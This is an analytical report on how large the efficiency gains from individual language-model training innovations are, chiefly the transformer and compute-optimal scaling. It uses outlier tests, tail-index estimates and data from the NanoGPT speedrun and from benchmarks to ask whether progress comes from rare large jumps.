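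The speedrun has a separate optimizer track, in which competitors may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some other settings. Its results show how much a careful search can improve even a strong baseline. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, mostly tuning and combining known methods. They cut the number of training steps from 2,990, the best human result, to 2,930, a gain of 1.02×. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists a later result of 2,726 steps by Claude Fable 5, a gain of 1.10× over the same human result. Most records in the main competition since January 2025 have been smaller gains than that, so a gain of a few percent from a new method could easily disappear if the old method were tuned as carefully.

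## Whether the largest gains are outliers

Most of the measured innovations in language-model training give gains of less than 2×, while some estimates for the transformer are in the hundreds. Whether the transformer is an outlier depends mainly on which estimate is right. A gain of 7× would be large but not very surprising next to the others, whereas 77× or 352× would be extremely improbable under a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the gains follow a bell curve, and fairly improbable under a power law. Compute-optimal scaling, usually estimated at 3.7×, looks like an ordinary innovation.

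### The gains side by side

Most of the language-model figures below come from Gundlach and colleagues. The 7.2× figure comes from the preprint by Ho and colleagues, and the vision steps from Hernandez and Brown.

| Innovation | Gain | Training compute (FLOP) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | 1.05× at most | 10¹⁵ | Ablation |
| RMSNorm | 1.09× | 10¹⁵ | Ablation |
| SwiGLU | 1.17× | 10¹⁵ | Ablation |
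| Rotary encoding | 1.44× | 10¹⁵ | Ablation |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× | 10¹⁵ | Ablation |
| Better tokenizers | 1.68× | Varies | Earlier literature |
| Normalization before attention | 1.87× | 10¹⁵ | Ablation |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2× | Varies | Earlier literature |
| Better data | 3× at most | 10²⁰ to 10²² | Earlier literature |
| Compute-optimal scaling | 3.7× | 1.3 × 10²² | Formula |
| Transformer | 7.2× | 10²⁵ | Fit to published models |
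| Transformer | 77× | About 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | Extrapolated experiment |
| Transformer | 352× | 1.3 × 10²² | Extrapolated experiment |
| Vision: GoogLeNet | 4.3× | About 10¹⁶ | Retrained network |
| Vision: MobileNet v1 | 2.6× | About 10¹⁶ | Retrained network |
| Vision: ShuffleNet v1 | 1.9× | About 10¹⁶ | Retrained network |
| Vision: ShuffleNet v2 | 1.2× | About 10¹⁶ | Retrained network |
| Vision: EfficientNet-b0 | 1.8× | About 10¹⁶ | Retrained network |

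The small and large gains are not directly comparable, because the small ones mostly come from tiny models and the large ones from formulas or extrapolations to much bigger models. If some of the small gains also grow with compute, the table overstates how exceptional the transformer is.

Mixture-of-experts is the most likely outlier. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) found that its advantage over ordinary transformers grows with model size and training budget. The 20× gain that Forethought cites comes from this paper. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, used its own scaling law to design a model with 17.5 billion parameters, which showed a gain of over 7×.

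### Leaving one gain out

One way to test for an outlier is to remove the suspect gain, fit a distribution to the rest, and calculate how often that distribution would produce a gain at least as large. The results in the next two tables were calculated for this report from the gains above.

For the transformer, the rest are the ten other language-model gains, with the upper limits for schedules and data taken at face value. Their natural logarithms have an average m of 0.541 and a standard deviation s of 0.416. The typical gain is therefore about 1.7×, and one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5. Ten values give only a rough idea of either number, so the log-normal version of the test uses Student's t distribution, which has wider tails than a bell curve. For a gain G and n other gains, the test statistic is

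t = (ln G − m)/(s × √(1 + 1/n)).

For 7.2×, this is (1.974 − 0.541)/(0.416 × 1.049) = 3.28, which has a probability of about one in 210. A plain bell curve, which assumes the average and spread are known exactly, would give one in 3,500.

The power-law version assumes that the probability of exceeding G is G^(−α). The simplest estimate of the exponent α is 1/m, or 1.85, and the corresponding allowance for a short list gives

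P = (1 + ln G/(n × m))^(−n).

These odds apply to an innovation chosen in advance. But the transformer is a suspected outlier because its gain is the largest of 11, and the largest of 11 gains will usually look unusual. The table therefore also gives the chance that the largest of the 11 would stand out this much.

| Gain | Log-normal, one innovation | Log-normal, largest in list | Power law, one innovation | Power law, largest in list |
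|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal scaling, 3.7× | 1 in 47 | 21% | 1 in 12 | 71% |
| Transformer, 7.2× | 1 in 210 | 5% | 1 in 22 | 46% |
| Transformer, 77× | 1 in 180,000 | 0.006% | 1 in 360 | 3% |
| Transformer, 352× | 1 in 3 million | 0.0004% | 1 in 1,500 | 0.7% |

The fit used to test compute-optimal scaling also excludes the transformer, because a possible outlier would widen the distribution and make other gains look normal. Even with the transformer excluded, the 3.7× gain from compute-optimal scaling is unremarkable. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the gain is only 2.4×, smaller than the figure for data. Compute-optimal scaling would be an outlier only at budgets where the old rule prescribes models that nobody trained. At PaLM's budget, for example, the formula gives a gain of 26×, which would have odds of one in 42,000 under the log-normal fit.

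The transformer's estimated gain of 7.2× is a borderline outlier under the log-normal and ordinary under the power law. The 95% interval around that estimate, 3.3× to 45.7×, corresponds to log-normal odds from one in 12 to one in 55,000, so this measurement alone can't show whether the transformer is an outlier. The later version of the study raised the estimate to 9.6×. The chance that the largest gain in the list would be at least that large is 2% under the log-normal and 33% under the power law.

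If the transformer's gain is 77× or 352×, the log-normal test rejects it as an ordinary innovation by an enormous margin. The power law also makes both gains unlikely, but the 3% chance it gives for 77× is not strong evidence of an outlier, because the 77× estimate depends on an extrapolation. The 352× estimate is even less certain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% in either direction and held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, their estimate for all innovations combined ranged from 485× to 35,860×. If the transformer accounts for the whole change, its gain at the low end is about 50×, and the power-law chance rises from 0.7% to 5%.

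The ten other gains are not enough to determine which distribution is right. They are about 2.8 times as probable under the best-fitting power law as under the best-fitting log-normal, a small difference for so few values. The log-normal also allows for gains below 1×, which developers would not knowingly adopt.

### Changing the list

The next table repeats the test with different sets of other gains. It gives the odds for one innovation chosen in advance.

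| Other gains in the fit | Number | 7.2×, log-normal | 77×, log-normal | 77×, power law | 352×, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tokenizers and data | 8 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Original list | 10 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Original list, with mixture-of-experts at 20× | 10 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 520 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 280 |
| Original list and five vision steps | 15 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 320 | 1 in 1,600 |
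| The same, plus three larger gains | 18 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 84 | 1 in 320 |

The three larger gains in the last row also come from Hernandez and Brown. They are the 14× gain that batch normalization's inventors reported, an 8× gain between two versions of a Go-playing program, and a 5× gain when OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota. Hernandez and Brown warn that the last two came mostly from single research groups. Choosing these gains because they are large also biases the test toward finding that the transformer's gain is not an outlier. Still, these examples show that gains above 4× occur elsewhere in the field.

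Adding more gains of the usual size hardly changes whether the largest gain looks like an outlier, at least under the power law, but adding one or two more large gains changes this a lot because they widen the distribution. If mixture-of-experts is really worth 20× at scale, there is a 12% chance that the largest of 11 draws from a power law would be at least as large as the transformer's 77×.

None of the five measured vision steps is an outlier compared with the others. The largest gain is GoogLeNet's, at 4.3×. Under a log-normal distribution fitted to the other four, the chance of a gain at least that large is one in 22 for a single step and about 23% for the largest of five. The test leaves out AlexNet because nobody has measured its gain.

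### How finely to divide an innovation

The test assumes that each row of the table is one innovation, but there is no standard way to decide what counts as one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations in just two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each. If the compute savings from 36 innovations had the same average and spread as the ten gains here, the chance that any one of them would be at least 7.2× would be about one in 1,200 under a log-normal distribution. The chance that the largest of the 36 would reach 7.2× would be 3%, close to the original 5%, because the longer list makes each large gain less likely but includes more gains.

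Dividing progress into finer steps usually makes the ordinary gains smaller too, and then almost any large gain looks like an outlier. The NanoGPT speedrun is an extreme case, since most of its 92 records are improvements of a few percent or less. A power law fitted to 91 of the records gives the other one, a gain of 5.95×, odds of less than one in a trillion.

The same competition has a track for a larger model. Gundlach notes that most of the improvement there came in essentially one step, when competitors brought over the techniques from the small-model track. So the same techniques appear as dozens of small gains in one track's record and as a single large gain in the other's.

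Dividing the transformer would have the opposite effect. A 77× gain split into four equal factors gives about 3× each, and a 352× gain split into five gives 3.2× each, so each would be smaller than the gain from compute-optimal scaling. The transformer combined several ideas, including attention, position encoding and the removal of recurrence, but these depend on each other. Attention without information about word order would be of limited use in a language model. Treating the transformer as one innovation is reasonable, as long as the other rows are comparable packages and not individual settings.

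### Gains as years of progress

Comparing a gain with the average rate of progress avoids some of these problems because it does not require a list of other innovations. At a halving time of eight months, or 2.8× a year, a gain of G× equals log₂(G)/1.5 years of average progress. The table also uses both ends of Ho and colleagues' 90% interval for the halving time.

| Gain | 8-month halving time | 2-month halving time | 22-month halving time |
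|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7× | 1.3 years | 0.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 7.2× | 1.9 years | 0.5 years | 5.2 years |
| 77× | 4.2 years | 1.0 years | 11.5 years |
| 352× | 5.6 years | 1.4 years | 15.5 years |

The first column agrees with Epoch AI's summary of the study, in which Ho and colleagues equate the transformer to almost two years of average progress and compute-optimal scaling to 8 to 16 months. An innovation worth two years of progress is important, but several could occur in a decade. One worth 5.6 years would account for more than half of the nine years that the study's headline gain covers.

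The comparison is partly circular because the average rate includes the transformer's own contribution. If the transformer gave a 77× gain, progress from everything else was slower than 2.8× a year, and the transformer's gain was equivalent to more than 4.2 years of that slower progress.

### How a large gain can leave no jump

A gain equal to several years of progress may not show up as a jump in the yearly figures if it grows with compute. For example, a new design might only match the old one in the year it appears, but its advantage might then grow by 63% a year as training runs get larger. The gain would be 1.6× after one year, 4.3× after three and 11.5× after five, and it would pass 100× in the tenth year. The yearly series would look the same if researchers had discovered a new 1.6× improvement every year.

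Compute-optimal scaling fits this pattern well, because the old and new rules hardly differed at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The transformer fits it only partly. On a logarithmic scale, 77× is about three-quarters of 352×, so by Gundlach and colleagues' figures, most of the gain was already available at 2017 compute levels. Growth with compute explains why measured progress continued after 2017, but an initial jump of 77× would still be visible.

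Gradual adoption could hide some of the transformer's jump in efficiency. Researchers kept publishing LSTMs for years after 2017, so a trend fitted to all published models mixes the two designs. The initial jump may also have been smaller than 77×, since the transformer's gain over the recurrent system GNMT was only 9×, or about two years of average progress. The test for a break in Ho and colleagues' data is too weak to distinguish between these explanations, though a smaller jump would be easier to miss.

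### Two changes and 88% of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues see progress as long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. They reconstruct a total gain of 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, the product of 352× from the transformer, 3.7× from compute-optimal scaling and 2.6× from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the transformer and compute-optimal scaling together account for 88%. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the paper's first version, gives 91% for the two together at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

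Some of this concentration comes from how the paper combines the small gains. The 2.6× matches a gain of 1.3× for four transformer refinements, measured together, times 2× for mixture-of-experts. If the refinements are worth 2.7×, as the individual training runs suggest, the two largest changes account for 81%. The paper also treats the refinements as equally valuable at every scale, but its fitted exponents differ slightly, at 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the 2017-style one. Taken literally, these exponents imply that the refinements' gain doubles between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

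The total also leaves out better data and tokenizers, which the authors considered too uncertain to include. Adding them, at 3× for data and 1.68× for tokenizers, lowers the two changes' share to 74%. If mixture-of-experts is worth 7× instead of 2×, the two changes' share of the original total falls to about 76%, but there is then a third scale-dependent change, and the three together account for 97%.

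The reconstruction may also leave out more than the reported gap suggests. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3,360× with Ho and colleagues' 22,000× and find a gap of 6.5×. But the 22,000× covers the nine years from 2014 to 2023, while the 3,360× covers 11 years. An eight-month halving time over 11 years gives about 93,000×, which is 28 times the reconstructed total. If that rate is right, the missing gains could come from many small innovations, better data or a few more large changes, and how concentrated progress was depends on which.

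A single skewed distribution can produce high concentration without outliers. In a sample of 11 gains from one power law, the two largest should account on average for about 46% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In the table of language-model gains, the transformer and compute-optimal scaling account for 44% if the transformer's gain is 7.2×, 58% if it is 77× and 64% if it is 352×. The lowest estimate therefore gives about the share that a single power law predicts. The higher estimates give larger shares, but these are still well below 88% because this calculation counts the small gains at full value.

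### Smooth trends and one skewed distribution

Models such as Ho and colleagues' assume a constant rate of progress, so a good fit does not show that the underlying innovations were small or regular. Averaging can also make progress look smooth. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 optimization problems on which commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. They attribute some of this regularity to the number and variety of the problems. Progress on individual problems is much less even. Ho and colleagues cite Sherry and Thompson's (2021) survey of more than 100 algorithm families, in which many stagnated while others improved enormously.

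The table is consistent with fairly smooth progress, but the known small changes can explain only part of it. The nine gains other than the transformer and compute-optimal scaling multiply to only 61×, even if none overlap. Including 7.2× for the transformer and 3.7× for compute-optimal scaling brings the total to about 1,600×. Reaching 22,000× would take another 14 innovations worth 1.2× each. Barnett's list suggests that there are enough candidates, but because gains tend to overlap, more than 14 would be needed.

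Scale-dependent designs can't explain all recent progress either. In its February 2026 essay, Epoch AI points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more naturally than a design whose advantage appears only as training runs get larger.

A third view is that small and large gains all come from one skewed distribution. Gundlach found that most records in the speedrun's larger-model track were modest improvements, and he takes this as support for a "great-algorithms view" of progress. But a single skewed distribution would also produce many small gains and a few large ones, so this pattern is not evidence for his view over the alternative.

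In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei describes compute multipliers that are mostly small with an occasional 10×, a mix that fits a single distribution quite well. About one innovation in 35 would exceed 10× under the power law fitted to the ten gains, and one in 670 under the log-normal. Amodei says the 10× gains come "every once in a while", which sounds closer to the power law's rate, although he gives no frequencies.

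Amodei treats the move to large-scale reinforcement learning in 2024 as separate from these multipliers. He describes it as "shifting the paradigm" because it changed what developers were scaling up. Under that definition, some of the most important advances would not appear in a list of efficiency gains.

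## What a short record can say about larger gains

The tests for outliers used only 11 language-model gains. It is harder to forecast how often gains larger than any of these will occur. With so few gains, that frequency would be uncertain by a factor of about 70 even if the measurements were perfect and no entries were missing, and the real record has both measurement errors and missing entries.

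### Estimating a tail from ten gains

Most real data follow a power law only above some threshold, if at all, so statisticians estimate the tail from the largest values alone. For k gains x₁ to x_k above a threshold x_min, the standard estimate of the tail index, called the Hill estimator, is

α = k / [ln(x₁/x_min) + … + ln(x_k/x_min)].

The index is therefore 1 divided by the average logarithm of each gain's ratio to the threshold. A few very large gains raise that average and lower the index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. The standard error is about α/√k. The chance that a gain above the threshold exceeds M times the threshold is M^(−α). *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) adds 1 to the formula for the index because its exponent describes the probability density.

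Suppose ten gains pass the threshold and the estimated index is 1.5. The chance that such a gain exceeds ten times the threshold is 10^(−1.5), or about 3%. But the standard error is 0.47, so the 95% range for the index is 0.57 to 2.43, and the chance could be anywhere from 0.4% to 27%. More data narrow the range slowly:

| Gains above the threshold | 95% range for the index | Chance of exceeding 10 times the threshold | Chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold |
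|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 to 2.43 | 0.4% to 27% | 0.001% to 7% |
| 50 | 1.08 to 1.92 | 1.2% to 8% | 0.01% to 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.41 to 1.59 | 2.6% to 3.9% | 0.07% to 0.15% |

These ranges use a bell-curve approximation, which is rough for ten values. For a perfect power law, an exact calculation changes the range from 0.4%–27% to 0.3%–19%, but the new range is hardly more useful. With an index of 1.5, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the next 30 gains above the threshold will exceed ten times the threshold. Across the 95% range in the table, that chance varies from 11% to nearly 100%.

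The Hill estimator also tends to be too high in small samples, by 11% on average for ten gains, which makes large gains look rarer than they are. Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, designed estimators that seldom exceed the true index, and found that a rescaled Hill estimator best balances caution and bias within a broad class. With ten gains, multiplying the estimate by 0.54 keeps the risk of an overestimate to 5%. This lowers the index from 1.5 to 0.81 and raises the estimated chance of exceeding ten times the threshold from 3% to 15%.

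Choosing the threshold adds another source of error. A threshold that is too low includes gains that do not follow the power law, and one that is too high discards useful data. Clauset and colleagues choose the threshold at which the fitted curve stays closest to the data. In a deliberately difficult test, this method worked well with about 1,000 or more values in the tail. They advise caution with fewer than about 50 values, even when the threshold is known. In simulations for *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026), the Hill estimator was sometimes substantially biased, and such bias strongly affected how often confidence intervals contained the true tail index.

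### How much depends on the transformer

The 11 language-model gains are very close to the worked example. With the transformer at 7.2× and a threshold of 1×, their logarithms add up to 7.39, so the index is 11/7.39, or 1.49. Raising the transformer's gain to 77× increases the sum to 9.76 and lowers the index to 1.13. The estimated chance that an innovation exceeds 10× then rises from 3.2% to 7.5%, and the chance that it exceeds 100× from one in 950 to one in 180.

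The effect is larger with a higher threshold, because the transformer is then one of fewer gains:

| Threshold | Gains above it | Index with 7.2× | Index with 77× | Index with 352× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 11 | 1.49 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| 1.5× | 7 | 1.80 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| 2× | 3 | 1.30 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

When all 11 gains are included, the change from 1.49 to 1.13 is slightly smaller than the standard error of 0.45, so knowing the transformer's gain exactly would still leave most of the uncertainty about the tail.

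An index of 1 or less has an odd consequence, which is that the distribution has no finite average gain. The average logarithm, which determines long-run progress when gains multiply, is still finite. Tails this heavy are also especially hard to estimate. Németh and Zempléni (2017), in *Regression estimator for the tail index*, report that several improved versions of the Hill estimator fail to get close to the true value at realistic sample sizes when the index is below 1. (They define the index as the reciprocal, so their condition is an index above 1.)

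### Counting exceptional gains

A simpler method is to choose a cutoff in advance and count the gains that exceed it, which requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. Suppose none of 30 innovations exceeds the cutoff. If each has a probability p of exceeding it, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so the record cannot rule out a rate of nearly one in ten. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 innovations with none above the cutoff.

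If one of the 30 innovations is exceptional, the 95% range for p is about 0.1% to 17%. The single success shows that such gains are possible, but gives little evidence about whether they come from one in every ten innovations or one in every thousand.

For the 11 language-model gains, a cutoff of 10× gives even wider limits. If the transformer's gain is 7.2×, none of the 11 passes the cutoff, and the upper limit is 24%. If it is 77×, one passes, and the range is 0.2% to 41%. Amodei's occasional 10× multipliers are consistent with either result. Counts also don't measure size, since gains of 11× and 1,000× each count as one.

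### Why so few gains cannot show the shape of the tail

The Hill estimator assumes a power law, but a log-normal distribution can look much the same over the range of the data. The next table compares the best fit of each distribution to the 11 gains, with the transformer's gain taken as 7.2×.

| Gain exceeded | Share of the 11 gains | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 64% | 68% | 55% |
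| 2.5× | 27% | 34% | 26% |
| 5× | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| 10× | 0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 100× | 0% | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 950 |

For gains up to 5×, the two curves differ too little for the data to distinguish them. They differ by a factor of 12 at 10× and about 100 million at 100×. Clauset and colleagues likewise warn that forecasts of rare events can "differ enormously" between curves that fit the available data equally well.

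A log-normal cut off at 1× can fit the 11 gains at least as well as this power law, because it can come arbitrarily close to the power law. The gains are about 13 times as probable under the power law as under the fitted log-normal, but that log-normal is not cut off and assigns an eighth of its probability to gains below 1×.

Clauset and colleagues tested how much data it takes to reject a false power law. They drew samples from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution and fitted a power law to each. For each sample, they generated artificial power-law samples and counted how many deviated more from their own best fits than the original sample did from its fit. They rejected the power law if no more than 10% did. With samples of up to about 100 values, the test on average did not reject the power law for any of the three distributions.

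Real data can remain ambiguous even with far more values. In the same study, the tail contained 580 values for US city populations and 3,455 for citations to scientific papers, but neither was enough to distinguish a power law from a log-normal. The log-normal was ruled out for only one of 24 datasets that other researchers had suggested might follow power laws.

### Failures, secrets and noise

Counting unpublished failures lowers the estimated chance that an attempt produces an exceptional gain. If researchers try 100 ideas for every one they publish, one exceptional gain in 30 publications is one in 3,000 attempts. Counting these failures does not change the tail index if all of them would have fallen below the threshold, because the Hill estimator uses only values above it.

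The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of how many attempts fail. In interviews with METR (2026), two frequent contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. One recalled tinkering for about 20 hours before seeing any sign of improvement for one record, and spending about another 20 on dead ends around a different contribution. The AI agents in Prime Intellect's experiment made about 10,000 runs for a 2% improvement, although many of those runs were variations on the same ideas.

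Secrecy can distort the estimated tail, because companies have more reason to hide a large gain than a small one. If the true index is 1.5 and companies keep half of all gains above 3× secret, even an unlimited number of published gains would give an index of about 1.82. The estimated chance of a gain above 10× would then be 1.5% instead of 3.2%.

Other selection effects work in the opposite direction. Gundlach says his group chose to test the improvements that had mattered most historically, which would tend to leave out small gains. Hernandez and Brown cite a similar warning from Grace, whose 2013 survey covered algorithms for problems such as chess and physics simulation. She advised readers to treat its rates of progress as optimistic, partly because fast-moving problems attract more attention and problems with good measures probably progress faster. Nobody knows whether these effects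 outweigh secrecy.

Very small gains are also hard to distinguish from noise. In METR's own speedrun experiment, two older AI models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when the researchers reran the programs. Picking the best of many noisy results makes such false gains likely. Real gains below the noise level can also go unnoticed. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes with rough savings of 0.5 to 4 seconds each, and none smaller. Counting only gains above a high threshold avoids most of this problem but leaves fewer gains to analyze.

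### Overlap and measurement error

The tail estimate also assumes that each innovation has a fixed gain, although gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues' separate gains multiply to 21.7×, and reducing that to the measured 7.9× requires shrinking the logarithm of each gain by about a third. If the same correction applied to all 11 gains, the index would rise from 1.49 to 2.2, and the chance of a gain above 10× would fall from 3.2% to 0.6%. That correction is probably too large for changes that researchers measured in a different way, but it shows how much the tail estimate depends on how overlapping gains are counted.

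Measurement error usually makes the tail look heavier. Suppose true gains follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 1.7× and a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 1.5. Only about one gain in 160,000 would exceed 10×. If measurements are also typically off by a factor of 1.5, about one measured gain in 1,000 would exceed 10×. Nearly all of those would be smaller gains that were greatly overestimated.

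The largest gains tend to have the largest errors, because they often come from extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues report margins of error of no more than 0.001 for the exponents in their scaling experiments, but they expect tuning, the assumed floor on loss and the choice of dataset to matter more. When they changed the gap between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents by 25% and kept the other fitted constants the same, their total gain ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. This version of the test exaggerates the uncertainty because it also changes the losses at measured scales, but even the narrower range they got with the loss held fixed is wide enough to change the estimated tail considerably.

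### More data from benchmarks and video games

One way around the shortage of measured innovations is to study records that people break more often. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, did this with 1,731 world records for finishing video games quickly, in 25 categories. They then applied a similar model to 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, with data up to November 2021. For the benchmarks, they used the formula

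ln(size of improvement t) = a + b × ln t + error.

Here t is an improvement's place in the sequence, and the improvement's size is the fall in the log odds of the model making a mistake. The constant a varies between benchmarks, and b, estimated at −0.57, describes how improvements shrink as a benchmark ages. The "power law" in the paper's title is this shrinking trend, not a power-law tail. The error term is assumed to be normal on the logarithmic scale, so improvements scatter log-normally around the trend.

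The standard deviation of the error is about 1 in natural log units, so a 95% interval covers roughly a 54-fold range of sizes. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that about one in 50 improvements should be an order of magnitude larger than the recent norm, but their calculation uses a factor of 7.4, or two standard deviations. For a full factor of ten, the figure is about one in 94. They checked that about 2% of the model's errors were as large as 7.4-fold, as predicted, but that is little evidence about improvements 100 times larger than usual.

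The shape of the trend is unclear even in this larger dataset. The benchmark with the longest history has only 13 improvements. When Erdil and Sevilla predicted the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks, assuming a power-law decline gave an average error of 16.9% and assuming an exponential decline gave 17.3%, too close to choose between them. Both did much better than assuming no further improvement, which gave an error of 24.0%. In the video-game data, a few large improvements that every model failed to predict caused most of the squared error.

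The researchers also noticed sudden changes in pace, when a game's records began to fall much faster than before. Only a few of the 25 series contained such a break, and none seemed to contain two, so the researchers did not try to model the breaks. The more than 1,700 records were enough to describe ordinary improvements but not these rare breaks, which would matter most for a forecast.

Waiting times between records also suggest that innovations are not drawn from a fixed distribution at a constant rate. If they were, each record would be harder to beat than the last. A result in the top 10% takes about ten attempts to beat, and the new record is then typically in the top 5%, which takes about 20. Waiting times would therefore grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 per record, but in both datasets they stayed roughly constant or grew slowly. Either the number of attempts rises quickly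 or people get better at making them, so past frequencies are an uncertain guide to future ones.

These improvements are also not compute-equivalent gains. A tenfold larger improvement in benchmark log odds does not mean a tenfold saving in compute, and some of the improvements presumably came from larger training runs. The one-in-50 figure supports the idea that improvements vary widely in size, but it can't replace a missing estimate of training efficiency.

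### What the NanoGPT records add

The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to the quantity of interest, since competitors reduce the time needed to reach a fixed loss. METR counted 82 records up to April 2026. After the 19th, contributors cut the time by a further 57%, and no single change contributed more than 8%. METR considered progress regular enough to estimate a steady price of about $2,500 in human labor for each 1% improvement.

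A few months later, two records improved the time by 1.69× and 5.95×. The 74 smaller records since January 2025 would have been almost no help in predicting gains this large. Of those 74, 42 were above 1.01× and five were above 1.05×, which implies a tail index of about 55. At that index, the chance that a gain above 1.01× would reach 5.95× is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

The count-based limit was much more cautious, but it also failed. None of the 74 records exceeded 1.1×, which gives an upper limit of about 4% for the chance that the next one would. Both of the next two did, and at 4% each, the chance of that is about one in 630. The process had probably changed, at least for the last record, which used a table of common token sequences, and neither method can allow for a new kind of idea like that.

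The early speedrun records have a different problem, which is that many of them used existing techniques. METR classified the records by where their ideas came from. Up to March 2026, imported ideas accounted for a speedup of 6.7×, adapted ideas for 3.0× and ideas invented for the competition for 1.6×. Large early gains therefore mostly reflect how far the starting program was behind existing research, not the typical size of new discoveries. Using an AI model's rough judgments of the hours involved, METR later estimated that an original idea took about eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as an imported one.

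The records are not independent either. Ten of the 38 contributors up to April 2026 produced 90% of the total speedup, so a sample of 82 records contains less information than 82 separate research projects would.

### From small models to frontier training

Even a perfect record of the speedrun would describe only innovations that work in a small model. Gundlach found no clear example of a speedrun gain that grows strongly with scale, and notes that some tricks may work only at one model size. Some ideas, such as the Muon optimizer, do carry over to large models, but the speedrun measured Muon's gain only in a small model, and the gain in a large one may be larger or smaller.

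*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme formula to show how a small-scale record could miss a large gain:

C = min(A, T) × T.

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. An experiment at that level of compute would show no gain from raising A to 1,000. With T at 1,000, the same improvement raises C from 10,000 to one million. The effect is unlikely to be this sharp for real innovations, but if it were weaker, small experiments would still miss some of the largest gains.

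The paper also suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they were increasing compute. If so, the distribution of gains depends partly on how fast training runs grow. If compute growth slowed, researchers might look for different kinds of innovations, and gains from the past decade would then be a poor sample of what they might find.
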